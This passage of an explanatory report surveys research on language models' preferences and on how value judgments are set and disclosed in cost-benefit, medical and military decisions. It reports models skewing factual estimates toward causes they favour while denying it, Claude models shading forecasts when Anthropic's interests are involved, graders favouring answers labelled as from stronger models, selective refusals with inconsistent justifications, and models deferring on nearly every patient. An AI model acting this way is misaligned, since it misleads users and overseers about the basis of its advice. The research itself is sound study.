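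The order of the options and the format of the response also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and found that listing the options in reverse, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes a simple bias toward the first option, but it can also hide such a bias, because a model that always picks "A" gets the same 50 per cent as a model that is truly indifferent.

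The task a model is doing can affect its trade-offs more than the wording of the question does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models forced choices in five settings: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and answering with no other task. It compared the utilities from each setting for 50 outcomes involving lives, money, animals, AI and world events. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of utilities across settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

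Part of that variation may come from the measure, because dividing by a utility close to zero gives a huge and unstable ratio. But when Trhlik and colleagues compared lives with a large sum of money, the ratio still varied by a factor of about 1.9. If the flood program's weight varied that much, it could be £3 million per death in one setting and £5.7 million in another, enough to change the recommendation from plan B to plan A. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

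Improving an option should never make a model less likely to choose it. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, comparing every version with the same 30 alternatives. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41 per cent of the comparisons without reasoning first, and in 59 per cent with reasoning. The test is strict, since even one small drop in the model's likelihood of choosing an outcome as it improves across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed in 74 per cent with reasoning, so a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent.

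Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models judge how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single set of preferences could reproduce the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's repeated choices combine several different rankings, which might explain this result.

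Models rank outcomes in broadly the same order across these tests. Trhlik and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, where 1 would mean an identical order, because the models nearly always put saving a life above receiving money and put nuclear war near the bottom. The tendency to rank nationalities unequally in forced choices also persists, at least in the models Zhou and Ackerman tested. However, the individual exchange rates are not stable across tests. "Ten American lives for one Japanese" describes how GPT-4o answered one kind of question in early 2025, and it is a poor basis for predicting what a current model would recommend in a hospital.

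### From forced choices to advice

Forced choices matter mainly if they are connected to the advice people get. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested for this connection in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred and, in separate conversations, which recipient a user should give money to. The two rankings were almost the same, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

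These figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary user. The models often refused to give advice, so the researchers supplied the opening words of a cooperative reply, or told the model to begin with them, and tried up to 100 times. The two questions are also very similar. But all five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, so the refusals followed their preferences too.

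The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. Three of the models cited a need to stay neutral in 27–30 per cent of refusals involving their least preferred recipients, but in only 1–2 per cent of those involving their most preferred recipients. For the most preferred, they nearly always said the choice was a personal decision. A user who saw only one refusal would have no reason to suspect that a preference had influenced it.

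Preferences had much less influence on the quality of the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if their essay or translation won a competition. Blind judges compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low, and preferred the former in 51 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. When models were told to try harder, judges preferred their work in 77 per cent of comparisons. Slama and colleagues likewise found that preferences had no consistent effect on test performance.

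Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences do not motivate behaviour, so seemingly misaligned ones are probably not a safety concern. That may be right about an AI pursuing its own goals, but it is less reassuring about advice, because a model can steer a donor toward one charity without making any extra effort for it. Predictions can also fail when a model makes decisions for itself. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes games in which models' final moves differed from those predicted from their answers to direct questions, most consistently in how much money they kept.

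### Estimates that move toward a preferred result

A model's preferences can also bias an estimate that should depend only on facts. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet depended on the answer, with money going to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In other conversations, the researchers swapped the causes. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without a bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should have landed on the good side half the time.

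Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. In one case, only an answer below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million spots and moving to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly promising an honest estimate. Reasoning of this kind often included denials of any influence, and the answers users saw mostly didn't mention it. The reasoning of Gemini and the Chinese model Qwen was more candid, often including statements that the estimate should help the good cause.

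As Hempel argued, values are not evidence, so the bet should not have changed the estimates. The bias may not be purely moral, because it was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

The bet is artificial, so Betley and colleagues also tried questions that people might really ask. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, than when the investment was in another AI company. They often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely admitted that it had changed the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias in their forecasts. In another test, programming agents graded answers that all came from one model but carried the names of different ones. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled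 as coming from more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude's agent but not from OpenAI's. (The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.)

The council could run into this problem if it told a model that it would evacuate the town at a 10 per cent chance of a flood and then asked for the chance. A model that favoured caution might give 12 per cent instead of 8. Councillors who had already allowed for caution in their cutoff would then count it twice, as they would with the flood program whose training penalised missed floods more heavily. The council could remove the most obvious cue by asking for the forecast without mentioning the evacuation.

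### Stated and inferred costs of a wrong diagnosis

Medical diagnosis allows a more direct comparison of a model's stated weights with the ones it uses. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, children with a fever, or babies who wouldn't stop crying. They asked each model for the probability of a particular illness and, separately, asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

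As with evacuating and staying put in the flood example, the expected losses from diagnosing the illness and ruling it out depend on how likely the illness is, while the loss from deferring is the same whether or not the patient is ill. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model rules out illness below 5 per cent, diagnoses it above 50 per cent and defers in between. Let a false alarm have a loss of 1. At 50 per cent, diagnosing and deferring have the same expected loss, so the loss from deferring is 0.5. At 5 per cent, deferring and ruling the illness out have the same expected loss, so the loss from a miss must be 0.5/0.05, or 10. Real answers don't follow such exact thresholds, so the researchers used a statistical model to find the losses that fitted them best.

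When asked how many times as bad a miss was as a false alarm, all the models tended to give a higher ratio than their decisions implied. If the imaginary model gave a ratio of 50, it should rule out illness only when the risk is below 1 per cent. A doctor who relied on that answer would expect it to defer on a patient with a 3 per cent risk, but it would send the patient home.

The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the two sets of costs.

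| Model | Match with stated costs | Match with inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage over the stated ones because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Even so, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning contradicted its stated costs in three out of four cases. Asking about a specific patient instead of the general task barely improved the stated costs. The study doesn't show whether a model would have mentioned its costs without being asked.

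The inferred trade-offs also varied. Some models deferred on almost every patient, as if deferring had no downside. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the question, the models became more decisive, even if the probability was only the model's own earlier estimate. A hospital that supplied better risk figures could therefore unintentionally change how its model traded misses against false alarms.

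Stating the desired costs in the prompt helped only partly. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little and others too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in an eighth of the tests with high reasoning and a quarter with minimal reasoning. A hospital that wants a miss to count ten times as much as a false alarm would do better to ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary software apply the cutoff. The ratio of ten would then be written down, and the hospital could check the probabilities against patient outcomes. The probabilities could still be wrong, but Yamin and colleagues found that mentioning the costs when they asked for probabilities made little difference to their results, which suggests that the bias in the giraffe estimates may be weaker in this kind of task.

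## Analytical methods that show how a result depends on its value parameters

A hospital that has set an error-cost ratio of 10 may want to know whether 5 or 20 would have changed its system's advice. Analysts can find out by recalculating the result for a range of value judgments and showing where the recommendation changes. If it changes at £5 million per death prevented, someone who cannot say exactly what preventing a death is worth may still be quite sure that it is worth more than that, and often this is enough to choose.

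### Break-even maps

In the flood example, plan A cost £40 million and prevented ten deaths, plan B cost £10 million and prevented four, and the recommendation changed from B to A at £5 million per death. Now suppose that plan A also prevents 20 serious injuries and plan B prevents 50. If *v* is the value of preventing a death and *w* the value of preventing an injury, both in millions of pounds, the net benefits are

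A: 10*v* + 20*w* − 40

B: 4*v* + 50*w* − 10

The table is a rough map of which plan wins where.

| Value per injury prevented | £2 million per death | £4 million per death | £6 million per death | £8 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Neither | B | A | A |
| £100,000 | B | B | A | A |
| £300,000 | B | B | B | A |
| £700,000 | B | B | B | B |

Plan A beats plan B when *v* is larger than 5 + 5*w*, so each £100,000 added to the value of an injury raises the break-even value of a death by £500,000. Two councillors who agree on £6 million per death will still prefer different plans if one values an injury at £100,000 and the other at £300,000. If the program gave an injury the same weight as a death, as the US casualty worksheet does, plan A could never beat plan B.

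The map treats the engineers' figures as exact. If plan A prevented nine deaths instead of ten, the break-even value in the top row would rise from £5 million to £6 million. An analyst can allow for this by drawing the boundary as a band. The range of values shown matters too, because a map that stopped at £4 million per death would not show plan A winning anywhere.

### Separate outcomes and visible weights

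A simpler method is to list each outcome in its own unit and leave the weighing to the reader. Sometimes the reader can rule out a plan without weighing the outcomes. If a plan C cost £12 million and prevented three deaths and 40 injuries, the council could drop it because plan B is cheaper and prevents more of both. But whoever draws up the list still chooses which outcomes to include, and they have to be outcomes that people care about, such as deaths rather than tons of nitrogen oxides.

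Multi-criteria analysis combines the outcomes using weights that everyone can see. The analyst scores each option on each criterion, often giving the best option 100 and the worst 0, then multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up. Suppose the council weights preventing deaths at 55 per cent and limiting costs at 45 per cent, and ignores injuries. Plan A scores 100 on deaths and 0 on cost, and plan B scores the reverse, so A wins by 55 points to 45.

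Then someone points out that the town could also do nothing. That option is now the worst on deaths and the best on cost, so plan B's scores become 40 on deaths and 75 on cost. Doing nothing gets 45 points and plan A still gets 55, but plan B now gets 55.75 and ranks first, although the weights and the facts about the river are the same. The 55 per cent weight used to apply to the difference between preventing four deaths and ten, and now it applies to the difference between preventing none and ten. The same weights therefore imply a value of about £6.1 million per prevented death in the first comparison and £4.9 million in the second.

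Analysts can avoid this by attaching each weight to a stated change, for example by asking whether preventing six more deaths matters more than saving £30 million. Oppla's *Sensitivity analysis*, guidance from a European website on nature-based solutions, also recommends varying the weights, one at a time or together, to see whether the ranking changes. Fairly small changes in the weights would eliminate a lead of 0.75 points.

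### Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves

Health economists often have to show a disputed value and several uncertain facts at once. An acceptability curve does this in four steps.

1. The analyst runs a model of the drug thousands of times, each time with different plausible figures for its effects and costs.
2. For each run, the analyst multiplies the QALYs gained by a cutoff, such as £25,000, and subtracts the extra cost.
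3. The share of runs with a positive result is the height of the curve at that cutoff.
4. The analyst repeats this for other cutoffs and joins the points.

Suppose a drug costs £15,000 more than current care, and five equally likely runs give gains of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, the drug is worth buying in two of the five runs, so the curve is at 40 per cent. At £35,000, it is at 60 per cent. A minister considering moving the cutoff from one end of NICE's range to the other could see how this would affect the drug.

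The curve is easy to misread because it shows how often the drug is cost-effective, but not by how much. In the example, the drug gains an average of 0.53 QALYs, at about £28,300 per QALY. At a cutoff of £29,000 per QALY, it is therefore cost-effective on average, but it is cost-effective in only 40 per cent of runs, so a committee that required a probability above 50 per cent would reject it. The health scores and the 3.5 per cent discount rate are also fixed in every run, so someone who rejects that rate needs a second curve.

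### Decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a similar display for medical tests and risk scores in 2006. It plots a test's net benefit against *p*, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of people the test correctly flags, FP is the number it wrongly flags, and *n* is everyone tested. The last term is the weight given to a false alarm. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10 per cent accepts nine false alarms to find one real case, so each false alarm cancels a ninth of the benefit of finding a real case.

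Take a test that correctly flags 80 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 200. At 10 per cent its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 1/9, or 0.058. That is as good as finding 58 cases in 1,000 people with no false alarms at all. If 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, the doctor can compare the test with treating everyone. (Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.)

| Cutoff, *p* | A miss compared with a false alarm | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of treating everyone |
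|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times as bad | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 times | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0.058 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.030 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 2.3 times | −0.006 | −0.286 |

The test is the best choice for anyone whose cutoff lies between about 3 and 29 per cent. Doctors whose cutoffs differ within that range don't need to agree on one before using the test.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, work through an imaginary study of men who may need a prostate biopsy. A doctor worried about missing a cancer in a young father would set a low cutoff for the risk of cancer that justifies a biopsy, and one treating an older man who dislikes invasive procedures would set a higher one. They plot cutoffs only up to 20 per cent because they think it would be unreasonable to require a higher risk.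 Their statistical model does better than the alternatives at every plotted cutoff above 2 or 3 per cent, so they would recommend it.

They also warn against using the curve to choose the cutoff. The range of reasonable cutoffs should first be set by a judgment about the two kinds of harm, and the curve then shows whether the test is useful within that range. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* reverses this order and calls the range "reasonable" because its model does better there than treating everyone or treating nobody. By that reasoning, the reasonable cutoffs for the test in the table would be 3 to 29 per cent simply because the test is useful in that range.

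A decision curve also depends on how common the disease is in the study sample. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* acknowledges that its net benefit was inflated because 33.8 per cent of its sample had sepsis, compared with a realistic 5 to 15 per cent in an emergency department. If a third of the people in the example above were ill and the test worked just as well, its net benefit at a 10 per cent threshold would rise from 0.058 to 0.25.

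Machine learning researchers rarely use such displays. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

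For people who want a single number, Flores and colleagues propose averaging a program's losses over a plausible range of cutoffs, such as 5 to 20 per cent. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, amounts to an average over every cutoff from 0 to 100 per cent. Cutoffs above 50 per cent are appropriate only if a false alarm is worse than a miss, and few cancer doctors think it is. The narrower average is better, but somebody still has to choose the range and decide how much each cutoff counts.

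### Values inferred from past decisions

Another approach is to work out what values earlier choices imply. A government that spends £10 million to prevent four deaths, and gets nothing else for the money, has acted as if preventing a death were worth at least £2.5 million. If it had refused to spend the money, it would have acted as if preventing a death were worth at most that much.

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published figures for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. A reader could easily conclude that the country valued a year of life about 150 times as highly when toxic substances threatened it as when disease did. John Graham, who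 called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder", estimated with Tammy Tengs in a second study, of 185 measures, that spending the same money differently would save 60,200 more lives a year.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the original sources. Of the 90 environmental measures in the second study, 79 had never taken effect. The most expensive item in the first study, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that no agency had proposed. If officials considered and rejected such a measure, that is evidence that they valued a year of life at less than the measure's cost per year saved. Money that was not being spent on these measures also could not be moved to a better use.

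Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted, companies might have adopted some of these controls voluntarily. Heinzerling thought it unlikely that firms would spend millions of dollars per year of life unless the law required it, and neither Tengs nor Graham told her which measures they had counted as in force. Heinzerling's criticism seems right on this point. It weakens the estimate of 60,200 lives more than it weakens the cost figures, since a measure can be poor value whether or not anyone adopts it. Medicine and injury prevention accounted for most of those lives anyway.

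Heinzerling also objected that environmental rules protect rivers and wildlife as well as people, so dividing their whole cost by the years of life saved makes them look worse than they are. Tengs replied that other measures had uncounted benefits too. In her *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (2002), Heinzerling accepted this but doubted that the omissions balanced out, because a helmet law, for example, does not protect ecosystems.

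The result also depends on whether the unit is a life or a year of life. According to a summary by Tengs for the think tank NCPA, controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade. That is at least $28 million per life, but the summary puts the cost at $5.4 million per year of life, so each life saved counts as only about five years of life.

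Even with perfect data, the method assumes that officials knew what their spending would achieve. If a ministry overpaid because of a bad forecast, its spending doesn't show that it placed a high value on life, and a successor that adopted the implied figure would be copying a mistake.

### Sensitivity auditing

All these methods take the model as given and change the numbers in it. Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues developed sensitivity auditing to examine where the model came from. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes an audit as covering the motives, power relations and hidden assumptions behind an analysis as well as its uncertain inputs.

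*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) lists seven rules for auditors. They should look for mathematics used to impress, unstated assumptions, and uncertainty that has been exaggerated or played down. They should also test the sensitive assumptions before critics do, insist on openness, ask whether the model addresses the right question, and vary the inputs thoroughly.

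Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, describe a review of a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers found 35 assumptions behind the figure. Workshop participants, including experts from the institute responsible for the estimate, ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the result and scored how well evidence supported each one. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support, starting with the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had specified when it asked for the estimate. The most troublesome assumptions were hidden in risk figures that the modellers had taken from other researchers, so changing the settings of the Dutch model would not have exposed them.

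Such an audit gives an overseer a ranked list of doubtful assumptions and, ideally, the name of whoever made each one. For the flood program, the figure of £4 million per death would probably be near the top.

The rule about uncertainty applies in both directions. Saltelli and colleagues cite tobacco companies that magnified doubts about the harm from smoking.

The method has no formula, so its results depend on who takes part. Saltelli and colleagues want to include affected citizens as well as experts, but somebody has to choose them, and power company engineers might list different assumptions than parents would. A hostile auditor can also find dozens of assumptions in any model, good or bad. Ranking the assumptions by their effect on the result gives some protection against this.

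### Proportionality with explicit parameters

A few researchers have tried to write down the comparison that the law of war leaves to commanders. The lawyer J. D. Wright proposed a grid that rates both civilian harm and military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. The grid classes an attack with substantial advantage and marginal harm as proportionate, and one with marginal advantage and substantial harm as excessive. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) points out that the grid's terms are vague too, so lawyers will argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive".

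Maathuis, in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), uses a formula. The model multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, then does the same for each military gain. An attack is

proportional if advantage ≥ α × harm

disproportional if harm > β × advantage

The moral judgment depends on α and β, and Maathuis gives no value for either. The two rules cover every case without overlapping only if β equals 1/α. If both were 2, for example, an attack with equal harm and advantage would be neither proportional nor disproportional. In a simulation of 1,000 scenarios, every scenario received a verdict, and 630 were judged "proportional".

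A later model, in Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), replaces the formula with a table of expert verdicts on 54 combinations of injury, death, damage to property and military advantage. When only physical harm counts, 34 of the 54 are proportional. Widening the scope to include psychological harm reduces this to 30. Since 34 out of 54 is also 63 per cent, the earlier figure of 630 may depend more on how the researcher drew up the rules than on real attacks.

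Maathuis also maps how the share of proportional verdicts changes as severe injuries and deaths become more likely. This map shows the effect of changing the facts but not the value judgments, which are in the 54 verdicts and stay fixed. A map that marked the combinations on which the experts disagreed would be more useful to an overseer.

Zając proposes that commanders set a "price tag" on each class of target for autonomous weapons to use. Every few days, they would decide how many civilian lives they could acceptably risk to destroy, say, a tank in a given sector. The weapon would estimate the civilian harm and not fire if the estimate exceeded that number. This resembles the American casualty cutoffs that varied with the target's importance.

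The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that assigning numerical values to targets trivialises a legal judgment by making it merely quantitative. Others argue that nobody can say a factory is worth a particular number of civilians, or know in advance how valuable destroying a radar station will be. Zając replies that people can rule out extremes even if they can't give an exact figure. Most people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one usually is not. He adds that pilots already carry out strikes under limits that their superiors set hours earlier.

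This reply shows that some answers to the question are wrong, but a weapon must be given one number, and the hard cases lie between 1 and 100. Zając's best defence is to set the number near the low end and accept that the weapon will pass up some lawful attacks. Still, a tag of 3 would permit three deaths even if the tank had broken down and posed no threat, which a soldier on the spot might notice. Explicit parameters seem more useful for making a commander state what an attack would have to be worth than for deciding whether to launch it.

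### What these methods miss

Changing one parameter at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. Suppose the council starts from £6.5 million per death and £100,000 per injury, which favours plan A. Plan A still wins if the council only lowers the value per death to £5.6 million or only raises the value per injury to £250,000, but plan B wins if it makes both changes. Saltelli and colleagues borrow an analogy that likens one-at-a-time testing to checking a scaffold made of several ladders by shaking each ladder separately.

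No map can show ten parameters at once. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer et al., 2020) recommends varying everything uncertain at once and reporting the range of results. This works well for facts but can be misleading for values, because drawing at random between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's produces an average that neither of them would accept and makes an ethical dispute look like a gap in the data. It is usually better to average over the facts and plot the result against the two or three most disputed values, though choosing those values is itself a judgment.

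Many parameters combine value judgments with facts. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1 per cent of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, doctors should prescribe it to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10 per cent. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the cutoff would fall to 5 per cent, with no change in anyone's values. A doctor who treats the cutoffs on the axis of a decision curve as pure preferences could therefore keep using an old one after a better drug arrives.

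The structure of a model is even harder to test than its parameter values. Changing the value assigned to a life could not correct the version of the flood program that ranked plans by benefit divided by cost. Lo Piano and colleagues suggest comparing the results of every set of choices the modellers could have made, but analysts can only try the choices they think of. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for America's nuclear waste, a safety model with 286 parts used a rate of between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year for water seeping down through the rock. Researchers then found chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which pointed to a rate of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as a uniform block, but the water was running through cracks.

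## Who sets the value parameters and what overseers are shown

Analysts can show a council the value at which a system's recommendation changes, but someone still has to choose the value and may not have to disclose it. NICE publishes its cutoff for new drugs, but the public learned of the Israeli military's limit of 20 civilians per strike only because journalists uncovered it.

### Experts, ministers, commanders and vendors

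| Who sets the parameter | Example | Who can change it | Who has a right to know | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert body | NICE's severity weights | NICE, after consultation | The public | Companies, patient groups and anyone else who answers the consultation |
| Elected ministers | NICE's cutoff since 2026 | The health secretary | NICE, which has to apply it | Parliament and voters |
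| Commanders | Casualty cutoffs | Senior commanders, the defence secretary or the president | Officers who plan and approve strikes | Their superiors, and Congress if it finds out |
| Vendors | What a health-care score predicts | The company | Nobody, unless a contract or law says otherwise | Customers, mainly by refusing to buy |

NICE explains its methods in a public manual, and companies can appeal against its recommendations. But its economists are unelected, which is one reason ministers took power over the cutoff. Voters can remove a minister, though few will choose an MP based on views about the price of a QALY. In practice, MPs hold ministers to account by questioning them in Parliament, and they can ask better questions if they know what a change will cost. For the new cutoff, MPs had to rely on outside estimates.

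Commanders face fewer outside checks. According to Just Security's *What Questions Should Congress Be Asking DoD About Civilian Casualties?*, the first Trump administration secretly changed the rules on lethal force abroad and refused to admit the new policy existed. A law for 2018 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on operations that caused civilian casualties, but these reports don't include how much harm commanders had been willing to accept. Fewer people inside the military can object, too. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm War in Iran* (2026), senators complained that the Pentagon had closed the civilian harm office at the command that runs its most secret special operations and had removed specialists from the teams that develop targets.

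Vendors set limits too, sometimes against their customer's wishes. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's conditions for military use of its model Claude. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the central question as who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits of AI in war. Anthropic's chief executive worried about domestic mass surveillance and fully automated attacks, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Pentagon said it did not want to end human oversight of attacks, but would not let a company impose conditions. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

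The Pentagon has a point that a company should not make military policy, although the conditions in dispute were at least visible and the government could refuse them. Customers have much less control over how a model weighs misses against false alarms, because its developer may never have measured this. A contract can't specify that weighting if neither side knows it, even though it can forbid particular uses of the model.

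### NICE's Citizens Council

In 2002 NICE acknowledged that it had "no particular legitimacy" to decide the social values of the people the NHS serves. It set up a Citizens Council to help, according to *NICE and Fair?*, a history of its methods. The council had 30 members from all walks of life, none with links to the NHS.

Like a jury, the members of NICE's Citizens Council heard from witnesses and debated a question that NICE had set. A report then went to NICE's board, which decided how to use the findings, as iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains. *Patient and public involvement* gives the usual reason for asking ordinary people, which is that doctors, companies and patient groups all have something to gain from the answer.

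In an early report on age, the council concluded that NICE should not value health more highly in some age groups than in others, though it could consider age where age affects a treatment's benefits or risks. In 2005, NICE published 13 principles on social value judgments to guide its committees, drawing on the council's views.

In 2014 NICE asked the council a harder question, how to trade fairness against getting the most health for the money. The council named values such as dignity, humanity and collective responsibility, but its members admitted in NICE's published report that they found it "difficult to define how they should influence the trade-offs". An analyst can't use such values in a formula that needs a numerical weight, such as 1.2 or 1.7.

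The council therefore seems to have been more useful for deciding scope rules, such as whether age should count, than for setting weights. NICE later commissioned a public dialogue of four workshops on its severity weights. The Social Agency, which ran it, said the main challenge was making the subject simple enough for people without training in health economics. Participants might do better if they chose between two concrete groups of patients and analysts worked out the weight their choices imply. NICE's health scores already come from questions of that kind.

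The council's influence faded. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* describes how NICE gave its committees increasingly specific rules, which left less room for judgment and raised doubts about whether its methods still matched the published principles. According to *Public values and plurality in health priority setting*, there is no evidence that the council met after 2015. Its successor, NICE Listens, holds occasional workshops. NICE recruited 28 people for one on health inequalities in 2021 and 23 for one on environmental sustainability in 2022.

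Even a well-run council can give bad advice. *Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* points out that widely held values can be racist or misogynistic, so popularity alone doesn't justify them. NICE's board could have rejected such advice because the council had no binding power, but it could also have ignored advice that was merely inconvenient. Requiring the board to publish its reasons for each rejection would be a sensible compromise.

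### Questions in Congress

NOTUS reported that, during the war with Iran, leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in its strikes. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego sent the defence secretary more than half a dozen questions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to civilian harm, and how a revised policy would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations. The answers could show who is checking for harm, but not how much harm those people are allowed to accept.

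In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed questions in *Questions for Congress* for members to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. How much a question reveals depends on its wording. A senator who asks how often Maven mistakes a lorry for a tank would get an error rate, and if she asks whether a person approves each strike, the answer is probably yes. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had already told senators that "humans make decisions", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. To learn the value judgment, she would have to ask how many civilian deaths an officer may risk to destroy a tank, who set that number, and when it last changed.

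### The bills of 2026

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The table draws on the comparison in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) and includes the relevant parts of the two chambers' annual defence bills.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Would it expose a casualty cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Records of "decision logic"; classified briefings on incidents | Possibly, to Pentagon reviewers |
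| Schiff | A named accountable commander; records of decision logic; systems that cleared staff can audit | Possibly, to Pentagon staff |
| Gillibrand | Audits of high-consequence uses; human review of uncertain outputs | Only if the audits cover it |
| Coons and Reed | Testing; categories based on how much human judgment a system needs | No |
| Slotkin | Bans on three uses, with a waiver for some autonomous weapons | No |
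| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' skills | No |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Human responsibility; testing; records of target selection data and logic | Possibly, to Pentagon reviewers |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | A wider policy on AI that influences the use of force, with traceable decisions | Only if the new policy covers it |

Whether the record must include a limit on expected civilian harm depends largely on what "decision logic" means. If a program rejects every strike with an estimate above 20, a complete record of its logic should include the 20. But if the limit is in a commander's order and the program only supplies the estimate, the record could be complete without it. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly requiring the record to include any such limit.

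Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to the subject of all the bills. It defines an "unintended engagement" to include civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Applying that definition depends on knowing how much harm the commander intended to allow, but the definition doesn't require the commander to write it down. The bill also covers systems that only recommend targets, whereas several of the other bills focus on weapons that fire by themselves.

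Senator Elissa Slotkin's waiver would let the defence secretary allow an autonomous weapon in extraordinary circumstances if its error rate is no higher than a trained person's. Suppose a soldier and a program each make five mistakes in 100 identifications. The soldier misses five tanks, and the program identifies five buses as tanks. Their error rates are equal, so the program would pass that test.

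Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) proposes a central register of failures and near misses, with a classified briefing for the defence committees at least twice a year. This would help to catch a program that strikes the wrong building. It would probably not catch a strike that killed 18 people under a limit of 20, because the system would have worked as planned.

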